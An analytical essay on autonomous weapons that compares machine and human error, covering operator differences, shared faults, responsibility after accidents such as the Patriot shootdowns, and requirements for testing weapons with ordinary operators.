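Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, conducted by a US Army mental health advisory team and known as MHAT IV. About 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians (unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging their property). Those with high anger were nearly twice as likely to report this as those with low anger. Seventeen per cent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and just under 10 per cent said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish its mission.

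*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives slightly different figures for the soldiers alone. Thirteen per cent had damaged property needlessly and 6 per cent had hit or kicked a civilian, so the overall figure of 10 per cent may be a little low.

The survey probably overstates misconduct among US troops in general because, according to the Sun Journal, the team chose units that had seen the most combat. But some troops may have hidden what they had done, because the units' own mental health staff handed out the questionnaires (Cooper, Newton and Yarvis, *Provision of Mental Health Services in Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07*). Some of the most alarming answers are about opinions, not acts. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that 44 per cent of Marines and 41 per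 cent of soldiers would allow torture to save a comrade's life. The Army's acting surgeon general asked people to remember that these troops had been seeing their friends injured.

Anger can explain only part of the mistreatment. Suppose half the troops were angry and twice as likely as the rest to mistreat civilians. If 10 per cent of all troops mistreated civilians, the rates would be about 13 per cent among the angry troops and 7 per cent among the calm ones. Even if anger caused the whole difference, removing it would prevent only a third of the mistreatment. Heavy combat could also cause both the anger and the misconduct. Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat were the strongest predictors of unethical behaviour.

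The survey is also indirect evidence about weapons. Kicking a man during a house search is a crime, but autonomous drones would not do house searches. The figures do not show how often soldiers fired at the wrong target, which is the rate an autonomous weapon would have to improve on.

The rate of misconduct can also change. In late 2007 and early 2008, one US division in Iraq gave its troops 60 to 90 minutes of ethics training, in which their own leaders discussed film clips with them. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training with 421 afterwards. The share who reported needless damage to property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36 to 59 per cent. There was no comparison group, and violence in Iraq was falling at the time, so training may not explain all of the change. Some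 soldiers may also have learned which answers their leaders wanted. Still, a fair test would compare an autonomous weapon with well-trained soldiers, not with those of 2006.

### Heller and the ideal soldier

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with a soldier who does not exist, one who sees the world accurately, reasons well, isn't affected by anger and reliably does what they intend. He cites decades of psychological research on how bias, emotion and physical limits distort people's decisions, especially in danger. Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers ever have, because sensors and AI are improving quickly.

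This is a fair criticism of rules that assume an alert and well-trained operator. But in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply that the case against autonomous weapons doesn't depend on ideal soldiers, and that Heller compares real people with an imagined machine. They want to compare people with today's weapons, which often work with poor data and are tested on limited samples. They add that the machines can make people perform worse. With some targeting systems, a person may have to approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

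The available evidence makes it hard to compare autonomous weapons with human operators. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of 'moral red line' on killer robots* (2026) describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in south-eastern Ukraine in July 2026. People had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, but its own software most likely chose the final target. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that it had no antenna for a human pilot. This incident alone doesn't show whether such drones are worse than human pilots. Researchers would also need to know how many Russia has launched and how often pilots on similar missions kill civilians.

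Schwarz and Renic also argue that a machine can't understand what it means to kill someone and so must not take over the decision. If they are right, differences between human operators are irrelevant, because even a machine that never made a mistake would be unacceptable.

Heller answers that an autonomous weapon doesn't decide anything, because people have already decided which kinds of people and objects it will attack. This is a reasonable description of how the weapons work, but it weakens the case that they solve the problem of human variation. The software doesn't get angry, but a commander who wants revenge can still set it to attack every vehicle in a village.

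### One mistake repeated by every weapon

A fault in one autonomous weapon may exist in every other weapon of the same type. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, accepts that people make mistakes and commit atrocities. But people tend to make different mistakes at different times, while a large number of identical weapons could fail together. They could even attack their own side, which Scharre calls "mass fratricide".

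Suppose there are 100 engagements, each with a 5 per cent chance of error. The expected number of errors is five, whether people or machines make the decisions. If people's errors are independent, the standard deviation is

√(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2.2,

so the total will usually be within about two of five. If one fault affects every machine, they are either all right or all wrong. There is then a 95 per cent chance of no errors and a 5 per cent chance of 100. The table also includes more accurate machines, which have a 1 per cent chance of a shared fault.

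| | Expected errors | Chance of more than ten errors | Chance of 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with independent errors, 5% error rate | 5 | About 1% | Practically zero |
| Machines with a shared fault, 5% error rate | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| Machines with a shared fault, 1% error rate | 1 | 1% | 1% |

The machines in the table are an extreme case. A real fault usually appears only under certain conditions, such as when a friendly aircraft's transponder is silent, and most of the 100 weapons might never encounter those conditions. But an enemy who discovers them can create them, making failure much more likely than it was in tests.

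Arkin compares a robot with a soldier, while Scharre compares an autonomous weapon with a similar one whose operator must approve each attack. The operator can be useful without being more accurate than the software, as long as they catch some of its errors. If operators independently catch 80 per cent of these errors, a fault that affects 100 engagements leads to about 20 wrongful attacks instead of 100. The first operator to notice the fault can also warn the others.

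The damage from a shared fault depends on how quickly someone can stop the weapons. If they attack one at a time and a supervisor halts them all after the fifth mistake, the fault causes no more errors than people would make on average. If all 100 weapons attack within the same minute, nobody will have time to intervene. A shared fault may be easier to correct, since one software update can fix every weapon, while five unrelated human mistakes may need five remedies.

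### People share errors too

People's errors aren't fully independent either. Patriot crews learned the same drills and the same trust in their screens, so a false track that fooled one crew would probably have fooled many others. If *r* is the correlation between any two errors, the standard deviation in the example is 2.2 × √(1 + 99*r*). A correlation of only 0.1 raises it from 2.2 to about 7.2, so days with 15 or 20 errors become much more likely. Training all operators to react alike reduces the differences between them, but it may also make them more likely to make the same error at the same time.

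Shared errors can also occur within one unit. During the 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, Ramos received radio intercepts suggesting that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement, a machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. If the three sources were independent and each was wrong one time in ten, all three would be wrong together only one time in 1,000. But soldiers who expect the enemy are more likely to mistake any movement for the enemy, so the second and third reports may have added little evidence.

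Ramos thinks AI might have helped by combining the sensor data and pointing out contradictions, but opposes letting it make the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos argues that telling these apart takes human judgement. The shooting supports the case for AI assistance better than the case for relying on human judgement, because experienced soldiers who knew the situation misread it. But it doesn't show that software would have done better, since an autonomous weapon given the same intercepts and signs of movement might also have fired.

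Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where targets are easier to tell apart. This is probably right on average. But the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns also happened in the sky, so the setting alone doesn't make a weapon safe.

### When a lower error rate is worth the risk

A machine that makes far fewer errors than people may be preferable even if it repeats them. In the table, the more accurate machines make one error on average instead of five, but they have a 1 per cent chance of making 100. A mass failure could do extra harm beyond the 100 separate errors, for instance by destroying a whole unit or starting a war. If this extra harm is as bad as *K* single errors, the machines do less expected harm than people when

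1 + 0.01*K* < 5,

which means when *K* is below 400. People are then the better choice only if the mass failure is worse than 500 separate errors. That seems unlikely for interceptors that shoot down drones over an empty stretch of sea. It is quite possible for weapons that face a nuclear power's forces in a crisis. If the machines' error rate is 5 per cent, the same as people's, any extra harm at all favours people.

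The calculation depends on knowing that the machines' error rate is 1 per cent, which is hard to establish when they share a fault. A thousand successful tests in clear weather are little evidence of how the machines will behave in a sandstorm. Scharre points out that testers can't check a complex system's behaviour under every possible condition.

A weapon with a lower error rate can also cause more errors in total if it makes people more willing to fight. For example, a 5 per cent error rate over 100 engagements produces five expected errors, while a 1 per cent rate over 600 produces six. Heller considers the greater willingness to fight the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, because democracies may go to war more easily when fewer of their soldiers will die. He replies that most weapons developed in the past century have had the same effect.

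### The officer who doubts an alarm

Differences between people can also prevent a disaster. Scharre's *Army of None* opens on the night of 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. The Soviet Union was already on alert because its forces had shot down an airliner bound for Seoul three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he couldn't be sure. The system showed only five missiles, which seemed too few for a first strike. The system was also new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Petrov was right, and the satellites had probably detected sunlight reflected from clouds. He couldn't order a counter-attack himself, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war.

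Petrov later said that his colleagues, who had a more purely military education, would have passed on the alarm. If so, the report that reached Moscow depended on who was on duty that night. People had also been in control when Soviet forces shot down the airliner, so human control did not guarantee restraint.

An armed force can depend less on which officer happens to be on duty by letting any of several officers stop a response. Suppose one officer in three would doubt a particular false alarm and stop the response. With three officers who judge independently, the chance that at least one stops it rises from 33 to 70 per cent. But if each would also wrongly doubt a real attack 10 per cent of the time, the three would block the response to 27 per cent of real attacks. That may be a good trade-off for nuclear retaliation, which can often wait, but it would be a very bad one for a battery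 defending a city against missiles.

Designers can also turn some of Petrov's reasons into rules for the software, for example by requiring confirmation from a second type of sensor. Such a rule would work whoever was on duty. It would not help with a kind of false alarm that nobody had foreseen, though a person may still notice that something makes no sense.

### Refusal and mercy

Soldiers can also refuse unlawful orders. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US soldiers and fleeing villagers and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked. Thompson got about a dozen civilians out, but many other soldiers took part in the killing or did nothing to stop it.

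Arkin argues that robots need not have the hatred or desire for revenge that leads people to kill civilians. But robots can still carry out the wishes of someone who feels them. *Crimes of Dispassion* notes that systematic violence has been a feature of colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide, so removing emotion doesn't guarantee restraint. A leader who wants a massacre now needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse, delay or report it. With enough autonomous weapons, the leader might need only a few people. Arkin wants to build legal limits into the weapons' software to prevent such attacks, but a government that controls the software could remove those limits.

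Refusal is still an unreliable safeguard. In the 2006 survey, 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Nearly all the Norwegian lieutenants who held fire in the sleep-loss experiment also stayed silent.

Mercy differs from refusal because it spares someone whom the law allows a soldier to attack, such as an enemy soldier washing clothes in a river. Heller argues against relying on compassion because the law doesn't require it, stress and anger do more harm in combat than compassion does good, and compassion sometimes has bad results, since the soldier spared at the river might kill someone the next day. The argument about the law is correct, but it also means that a comparison based only on legal compliance leaves out mercy, even though a weapon that obeyed the law perfectly could still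 kill people whom some soldiers would have spared.

It is unclear how many people mercy saves. Arkin cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15 per cent of 400 American soldiers in the Second World War had fired at the enemy during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the opportunity. Arkin treats this as evidence that soldiers often fail to fight, but some of them may not have wanted to kill. Historians have since questioned whether Marshall collected the figures systematically.

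The weapon has to be safe enough with an operator who accepts the alarm and follows the order, because a designer can't assume that whoever is on duty will act as Petrov or Thompson did. Where there is time, the few people who would doubt the alarm or refuse the order should also be able to stop an attack without a superior's permission.

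## Responsibility when operators fall short

Suppose a weapon is safe only when its best operators use it, because they notice false tracks and stop the launch. If an ordinary operator misses a false track and a friendly pilot dies, an inquiry can blame the operator or the people who fielded a weapon that ordinary operators couldn't use safely. The US Army faced this choice after a Patriot battery shot down a Navy F/A-18 in 2003.

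### The proposed reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director, whose order to ready the launchers had set off an automatic launch. The board faulted the director for not aborting the missile in flight when there was enough evidence to do so.

Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and calls the finding hindsight bias. Once investigators know that a missile hit a friendly jet, the clues look more obvious than they did at the time. He argues that the crews in both 2003 shootdowns "did what they had been trained to do", and that their commanders' attitudes and widespread overconfidence in Patriot reinforced the training. He also doubts that the launch crew, whose system showed a ballistic missile, knew for certain that they had engaged the jet.

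To check for hindsight bias, an inquiry could put 20 qualified directors through the same few minutes in a simulator, without telling them how the real case ended, and count how many abort the missile. If 18 do, the original director fell below a standard that the Army could fairly expect, but if only two do, a reprimand would punish that director for not being exceptional. The count would probably be too high, because people in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

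If the crews did as the Army had trained them, as Hawley says in their defence, the people who set the training are responsible for it. Commanders also bear some responsibility for the arrangement that led to the director's error, with batteries in automatic mode and launchers on standby. Because that arrangement was at most ten days old, a director who didn't know that readying the launchers would fire them may never have had a chance to learn it. A director who knew but forgot made a personal mistake, though the Army later showed with Weapon Safe that a design change could guard against it.

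### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. The nearest operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident to human error. A presidential commission found deeper problems in the system, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor without "human failures".

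Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At very steep angles, the computer rejected its readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

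Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Under the American rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot can't make use of that time, the failure counts as the pilot's. The same would happen to the operator of a weapon that passes its tests because it gives a warning eight seconds before launch, if nobody checks what ordinary operators can do in that time.

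Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the overdoses were publicised, nearly two years after the first one, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. A shootdown is usually such an accident, so armed forces have a good reason not to name a culprit in the first few days.

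Elish studies how the public and the press assign blame rather than legal liability. A few selected cases also can't show how common the pattern is. The case of the Patriot director fits the pattern only in part, because the director did give the order that led to the launch and the Army's board also criticised the training.

### Who has to understand the weapon

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets a condition meant to prevent mismatches between control and blame. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be "in the position to understand" what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Actual understanding is not required, so a commander who skips a briefing on the weapon's limits still meets the condition, but one who was never offered a briefing may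 not.

The condition fails if no single person understands both the weapon and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. The Patriot missile system came close to this before 2003, when testers knew about software errors that the operators' course didn't cover.

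Responsibility can also come from an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, an operator who hides having been awake for 30 hours is responsible for taking the watch, even if nobody that tired could have reacted in time. If the operator reported it and the commander ordered them to the screen anyway, the commander is responsible instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible.

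Commanders may find it hard to meet the condition. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in the particular place it would be used, whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its operators are trained. Official procedures can require a general to assess all this without giving the general the ability to do so.

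The condition's main weakness is that one person is enough to satisfy it. A weapon could meet it because its chief engineer understands the weapon and accepts responsibility, even if none of its 300 crews do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present the condition as necessary for control, not as a guarantee of good conduct. But if a weapon is safe only when its operator catches its mistakes, the operator on every shift has to understand it, and an engineer in another country can't substitute for them.

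### Measuring an operator's influence

It seems unfair to blame operators for outcomes they could hardly influence, so a measure of their influence would help. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a score from 0 to 1. It is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows everything the machine measured, concluded and recommended. For a weapon whose operator has the final word, this simplifies to

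score = H(X|Y) / H(X),

where X is the operator's decision to attack or not and Y is the machine's recommendation. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain in advance has an entropy of 0. H(X) is the uncertainty about the operator's decision before one knows the recommendation, and H(X|Y) is what remains afterwards.

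Suppose the machine recommends attacking half of all objects, and the operator departs from its recommendations at random in a share *q* of cases. The operator then also attacks half of the objects, so H(X) is 1 and the score is

−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*).

An operator who departs 10 per cent of the time scores 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47. The table also gives the share of correct decisions, assuming the machine is right 95 per cent of the time and is wrong equally often in both directions.

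| Operator | Departs from the machine | Score | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 0% | 0 | 95% |
| Departs at random, rarely | 2% | 0.14 | 93% |
| Departs at random, more often | 10% | 0.47 | 86% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 100% | 0 | 5% |
| Corrects four in five of the machine's errors and changes nothing else | 4% | 0.24 | 99% |

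Randomly disagreeing with the machine raises an operator's score but makes the decisions worse. The best operator in the table scores about half as much as one who overrides the machine at random 10 per cent of the time. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends changes every outcome but scores 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision. The score measures one kind of influence, which is how independent a decision is of the machine, and doesn't measure how good the decision is.

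Douer and Meyer's own calculations for weapons avoid this problem by assuming a rational operator, who knows how reliable the machine is and overrides it only when the evidence justifies it. The score then rises with the operator's sensitivity and falls with the machine's, dropping below 0.2 when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator. Two operators of the same weapon can therefore differ considerably in their influence on what it does. The score also depends on how much weight the operator and the machine each give to different mistakes. In one calculation with a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, it rose from under 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5 when their weightings were very different.

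Real people are less rational. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students judge whether rectangles on a screen came from a longer or a shorter group, with advice from an automated classifier. For half of the students, the groups overlapped so much that the students' own sensitivity was only 1. When these students had a classifier with a sensitivity of 2.3, using it optimally would have given them a score of 0.12. They actually scored 0.46, which means they had more influence than they should have had. The combined sensitivity of student and classifier was 2.0, so they would have done better to follow the classifier every time.

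The score is also an average over many decisions, so it can't measure how much the Patriot director was to blame for a single decision. The model leaves out time, fatigue, stress and training, so it can give the same score to an operator who must approve each attack and one who must stop it, although these are very different tasks. If a law required a minimum score, crews could meet it by overriding the machine at random.

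A low score predicted before an accident can still be a useful warning. If an operator is likely to add almost nothing to the machine's judgement, an armed force shouldn't tell that person, or the public, that the operator is the safeguard. Douer and Meyer warn that doing so puts operators at risk of unjustified legal liability and of blaming themselves for deaths they did little to cause.

### Dividing the duties

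In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory divide the work of keeping people in control among regulation, design, testing, training and command. They also call for "clear lines" of accountability. The table shows one way to draw such lines for an autonomous weapon.

| Who | Main duties | Answers for a wrongful attack if |
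|---|---|---|
| Operator | Report being unfit, follow the training, stop attacks that look wrong | Most operators with the same training, information and rest would have stopped it |
| Commander | Match the crew to the weapon, its mode and the mission | The commander knew or should have known that this crew could not supervise it |
| Trainer | Teach known faults and refuse certificates to people who can't handle them | The course hid a known fault, or the operator passed without showing the skill |
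| Designer | Build for the people who will use the weapon and disclose its faults | The weapon needed skill that those people were unlikely to have |
| State | Set standards, pay for enough staff and training, investigate, compensate | The attack was unlawful, whether or not any one person was at fault |

Suppose a designer tests a weapon only with instructors, who stop 95 per cent of mistaken launches, while ordinary crews stop 60 per cent. The designer is at fault for not testing the people who would use it. If the designer had tested ordinary crews and reported the 60 per cent figure, but the defence ministry bought the weapon anyway, the ministry would be at fault. A commander who gives the weapon to an exhausted crew when a rested one is available is also at fault. An operator who misses a false track has done no worse than many colleagues and should not be blamed unless they were neglecting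 their duty, for example by watching a film.

The commander's failure doesn't excuse the designer's, and each can be fully responsible for their own. But with so many people involved, each can blame someone else, so an armed force should name who holds each duty before it uses the weapon. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes a record of each deployment that identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system.

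According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that people must remain responsible because accountability can't pass to machines. This does not settle which people are responsible. For commanders, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* adapts a test from the International Criminal Court's founding treaty. Commanders are responsible if they knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out and failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful use.

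Criminal law will probably not cover many accidents, because it usually requires knowledge or intention, which a crew that makes an honest mistake lacks. The state can still owe the victims an explanation and compensation. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes treaty wording for cyber weapons that would make the authorising state responsible whether or not an operator took part in a targeting decision. The state could avoid responsibility by showing that human control had exceeded a set minimum and that the system had acted outside its programmed limits. This exception would be hard to defend for physical weapons, because victims need protection precisely when a weapon acts outside its limits.

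Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that people who supervise systems too fast for them may choose not to intervene, even when things seem to be going badly, to avoid blame. This is another reason not to punish operators for stopping a valid attack.

### Advance directives

Devitt would move much of the responsibility to commanders, who would record their decisions in an "advance control directive" before the weapon is used. Devitt models this on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. The commander would state which missions and conditions the weapon is authorised for, what risks are acceptable and what legal limits apply. The directive would also separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander has authorised, and would require the weapon to keep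 records for later review.

Before signing, the commander would rehearse with lawyers, engineers and other experts in a simulator. They would slow the simulation of a fast weapon, such as a missile interceptor, enough to examine each decision, and speed up the simulation of a slow one, such as an underwater drone on a long patrol. More senior commanders would need to understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

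The proposal suits operators who differ, because it leaves hard judgements to people who are rested and have time and advice. Devitt expects commanders' attitudes to risk to change what the weapon may do, so two commanders could still sign quite different directives for the same drone. But an investigator could read both and see which risks each commander had accepted. The signature means little if the commander didn't know the facts. Devitt compares the signature to a patient's consent, which misleading or insufficient information can invalidate. A manufacturer that conceals a fault would therefore remain responsible for it.

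One objection is that no directive can cover every situation. Devitt concedes that plenty of evidence shows advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and in ways nobody discussed. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt replies that an armed force can restrict a machine to a few functions people can plan for, and that the machine won't change its mind about the agreement. This reply is fairly convincing for a torpedo that a crew sends to disable one ship, but much less so for drones that search a town for weeks.

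A directive could require the weapon to hold fire in any situation the directive doesn't cover. That would help only if the weapon could recognise such situations, and it may not. In Devitt's example, a sensor is 95 per cent confident that a cardboard decoy is an enemy truck. In 2003, a directive that allowed Patriot to fire at ballistic missiles would not have prevented the loss of the F/A-18, because the software reported a ballistic missile. The directive would have shown who had authorised automatic mode and whether anyone had told that person about false tracks. If someone had, the commander who accepted the risk would have borne more responsibility than the director who gave the order.

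## Writing and testing requirements for operators who differ

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that 97 people were wounded. A Patriot battery was defending the nearby air base but never fired. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an inquiry by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, the battery had been running for more than 100 hours. Patriot's designers had expected it to run for only a few hours at one site before moving.

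Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and made a rounding error when it converted the count. The error grew by about 0.0034 seconds an hour. The computer used the time and the speed of a suspected Scud to predict where the radar should search for it next. After 100 hours the clock was wrong by a third of a second, which moved the search area by 687 metres, so the battery didn't engage the missile.

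The Army had known about the problem for two weeks. On 11 February, it received Israeli data showing that the search area shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Patriot can't track a Scud once the shift reaches 50 per cent, and the shift grows in proportion to running time, so the limit was about 8 × 50 / 20 = 20 hours. The Army did not work out this limit. It changed the software, but the new version reached Dhahran the day after the attack. On 21 February, the Army warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock and taken 60 to 90 seconds.

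Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* that the Army didn't prioritize the upgrade because specialists discounted the possibility of such long runs. Army officials told GAO that arranging transport in wartime caused the delay. Both explanations could be true. Even with a perfect clock, the battery might have missed the Scud. But the designers had made a false assumption about how people would use the weapon, so greater skill at the screen would not have helped the crew much. The crew could easily have followed an instruction to restart the weapon every eight hours.

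### Describing the users

Human systems integration is the work of fitting a system to its users. It covers the number of people the system needs, their abilities and training, and the design of screens and controls. A target audience description sets out who the users will be. *Human Systems Integration (HSI)*, from DAU, the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff, explains that this description sets limits on the human performance a designer can require.

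The description of an autonomous weapon's users should include their ranks and job titles, along with the range of their practice hours, time since qualification, aptitude scores, language skills and likely sleep. Simpkiss (2009), in *Human Systems Integration Requirements Pocket Guide*, tells US Air Force staff to ask whether recruits' cognitive abilities or experience will change, and whether current entrance tests will find people who can operate the system. Simpkiss also warns against assuming that the operator is the only user. In 2003, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked query codes that somebody should have loaded beforehand.

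Conscripts have little time to train. If they serve for 12 months and qualification takes eight, no conscript ever has more than four months' experience as a qualified operator. Such a force needs a weapon that people can learn to operate quickly, or a small professional crew to make the hardest decisions.

Reservists may have qualified years ago on different software. Simpkiss asks whether a new system will change which reserve forces, civilians and contractors need training. Testers could also test the system with reservists in their first week back, since a war may not leave time for a long refresher course.

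A foreign buyer's operators may differ in training, working hours and language from the people the manufacturer tested. The manufacturer can describe its test group, but the buyer still has to test its own crews. Both should also describe the operators expected in wartime, because a brigade that loses most of its operators in a week, as one in Ukraine reportedly did, will soon be using replacements from a shortened course.

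### Why percentiles suit reach better than judgement

Designers have a well-established method for accommodating differences in body size. The US military's main standard is MIL-STD-1472, and the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* (1999) is an older edition of it. Designers commonly plan for body dimensions from the 5th to the 95th percentile, leaving out the smallest and largest 5 per cent on each measurement. For example, a switch behind an opening must be close enough for a woman with a 5th-percentile reach, and the opening must be wide enough for a man with a large gloved hand.

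This works well because a person's arm length hardly changes between a morning and a night shift, anyone can measure it with a tape, and the same measurement is useful for every weapon. If a person with short arms can reach the switch, people with longer arms almost certainly can too.

Judgement is much harder to treat this way. An operator's speed can change overnight, and someone who stays attentive with one display may not with another. There is also no single low end to design for. An operator who demands near-certainty before firing is among the least likely to shoot down friendly aircraft, but also among the most likely to let a missile hit a city.

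Percentiles are also difficult to combine. A designer might leave out the weakest 5 per cent of operators on each of five abilities, such as speed and memory. If the abilities were unrelated, the design would suit only 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, of operators. In practice abilities are correlated, so the design would suit more operators than this, but it could still suit far fewer than 95 per cent.

A better approach is to rank people by how well they perform the task. The 5th-percentile operator is someone who stops mistaken engagements less reliably than 95 per cent of colleagues when using the same weapon late in a watch. This reliability depends on the weapon's display, so a designer cannot look it up in a table. The armed force therefore has to test ordinary operators with the weapon while it is still a prototype.

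Ding finds that accidents are more likely when developers hear from operators only in the final tests, when it is too late to change the basic design. In 2017, the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations also found problems with the ship's navigation software. Ding's four cases can't show how often early feedback prevents accidents, but changing a prototype is usually cheaper than changing a finished ship.

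CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, similarly advises programme offices to develop performance measures early with testers and operators, and to keep revising them. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon involve testers in planning how to buy a weapon. The Pentagon agreed, and in March 2026 it was still planning to revise its test policies.

### Reliability for a given user

A manufacturer's claim that a weapon is 99 per cent reliable means little unless it specifies the task and the user. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article in a journal of military ethics, gives the example of a rifle that jams more often in a sandy desert than in a forest. A trained marine who keeps sand out of it may still get better results in the desert than a novice would in a laboratory. The article proposes judging a weapon's reliability for a particular task and user.

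Operators differ in how well they can predict what the weapon will do. An anti-radiation missile usually flies towards the strongest radio source in its search area, and generally can't tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. An operator who understands this won't launch it where both are present. A less knowledgeable operator may launch it there, and the missile may destroy the civilian transmitter while working exactly as designed.

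The article attributes such an attack to the users' ineptitude, which is fair if they had proper training and ignored it. But a manufacturer could use the same reasoning to blame every failure on inept users. To prevent this, the buyer and manufacturer have to agree before the test on who the users will be. If those users then misuse the weapon at a high rate, the weapon has failed its requirement.

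The article also argues that no general assessment of reliability can be authoritative for every user. That is true of individuals, but an armed force buys a weapon for thousands of people and can't test each of them first. It can test a random sample and report the average and spread of the results.

### Design choices and their costs

An armed force has several ways to make a weapon safe when its operators differ. In a hypothetical example, 80 of 100 operators each fail to stop 5 per cent of mistaken engagements, and the other 20 each fail to stop 25 per cent, which gives an average of 9 per cent. The table shows what various changes might achieve under the assumptions explained below.

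| Design choice | Mistakes that get through, per 100 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9 | None |
| Clearer display | 4.5 | Redesign and retraining |
| Stricter selection | 6.5 | 22 of 100 candidates rejected |
| Narrower targets, area and time | 4.5 | Valid targets outside the limits escape |
| Second operator | 0.8 to 4.7 | Twice the staff |
| No attack without an answer | 3 | 6 per cent of valid attacks lost |
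| Monitoring the operator | 6.6 | Many false alarms |

A display designed for weaker operators might halve the share of mistakes that each operator misses. The weaker group would benefit most, but it would still miss 12.5 per cent of mistakes, down from 25 per cent. A new display can also make experts perform worse for a while. The Navy's review after the McCain collision found that designers tend to add automation without considering its effect on operators skilled with older equipment.

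Selection would reduce the rate to 5 per cent if a test identified the weaker operators perfectly. A more realistic test might catch 70 per cent of them and wrongly reject 10 per cent of the others. The force would lose 14 weak candidates and eight good ones, and the rate would fall only to 6.5 per cent. Selection works best when there are many more candidates than posts, which is least likely after heavy losses.

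In the table, narrower limits, which keep the weapon away from air routes and switch it off sooner, are assumed to prevent half of the mistaken engagements. They are probably the best choice where the mission allows them, because they don't depend on anyone's reactions. However, some real targets will be outside the area or arrive after the weapon has switched off.

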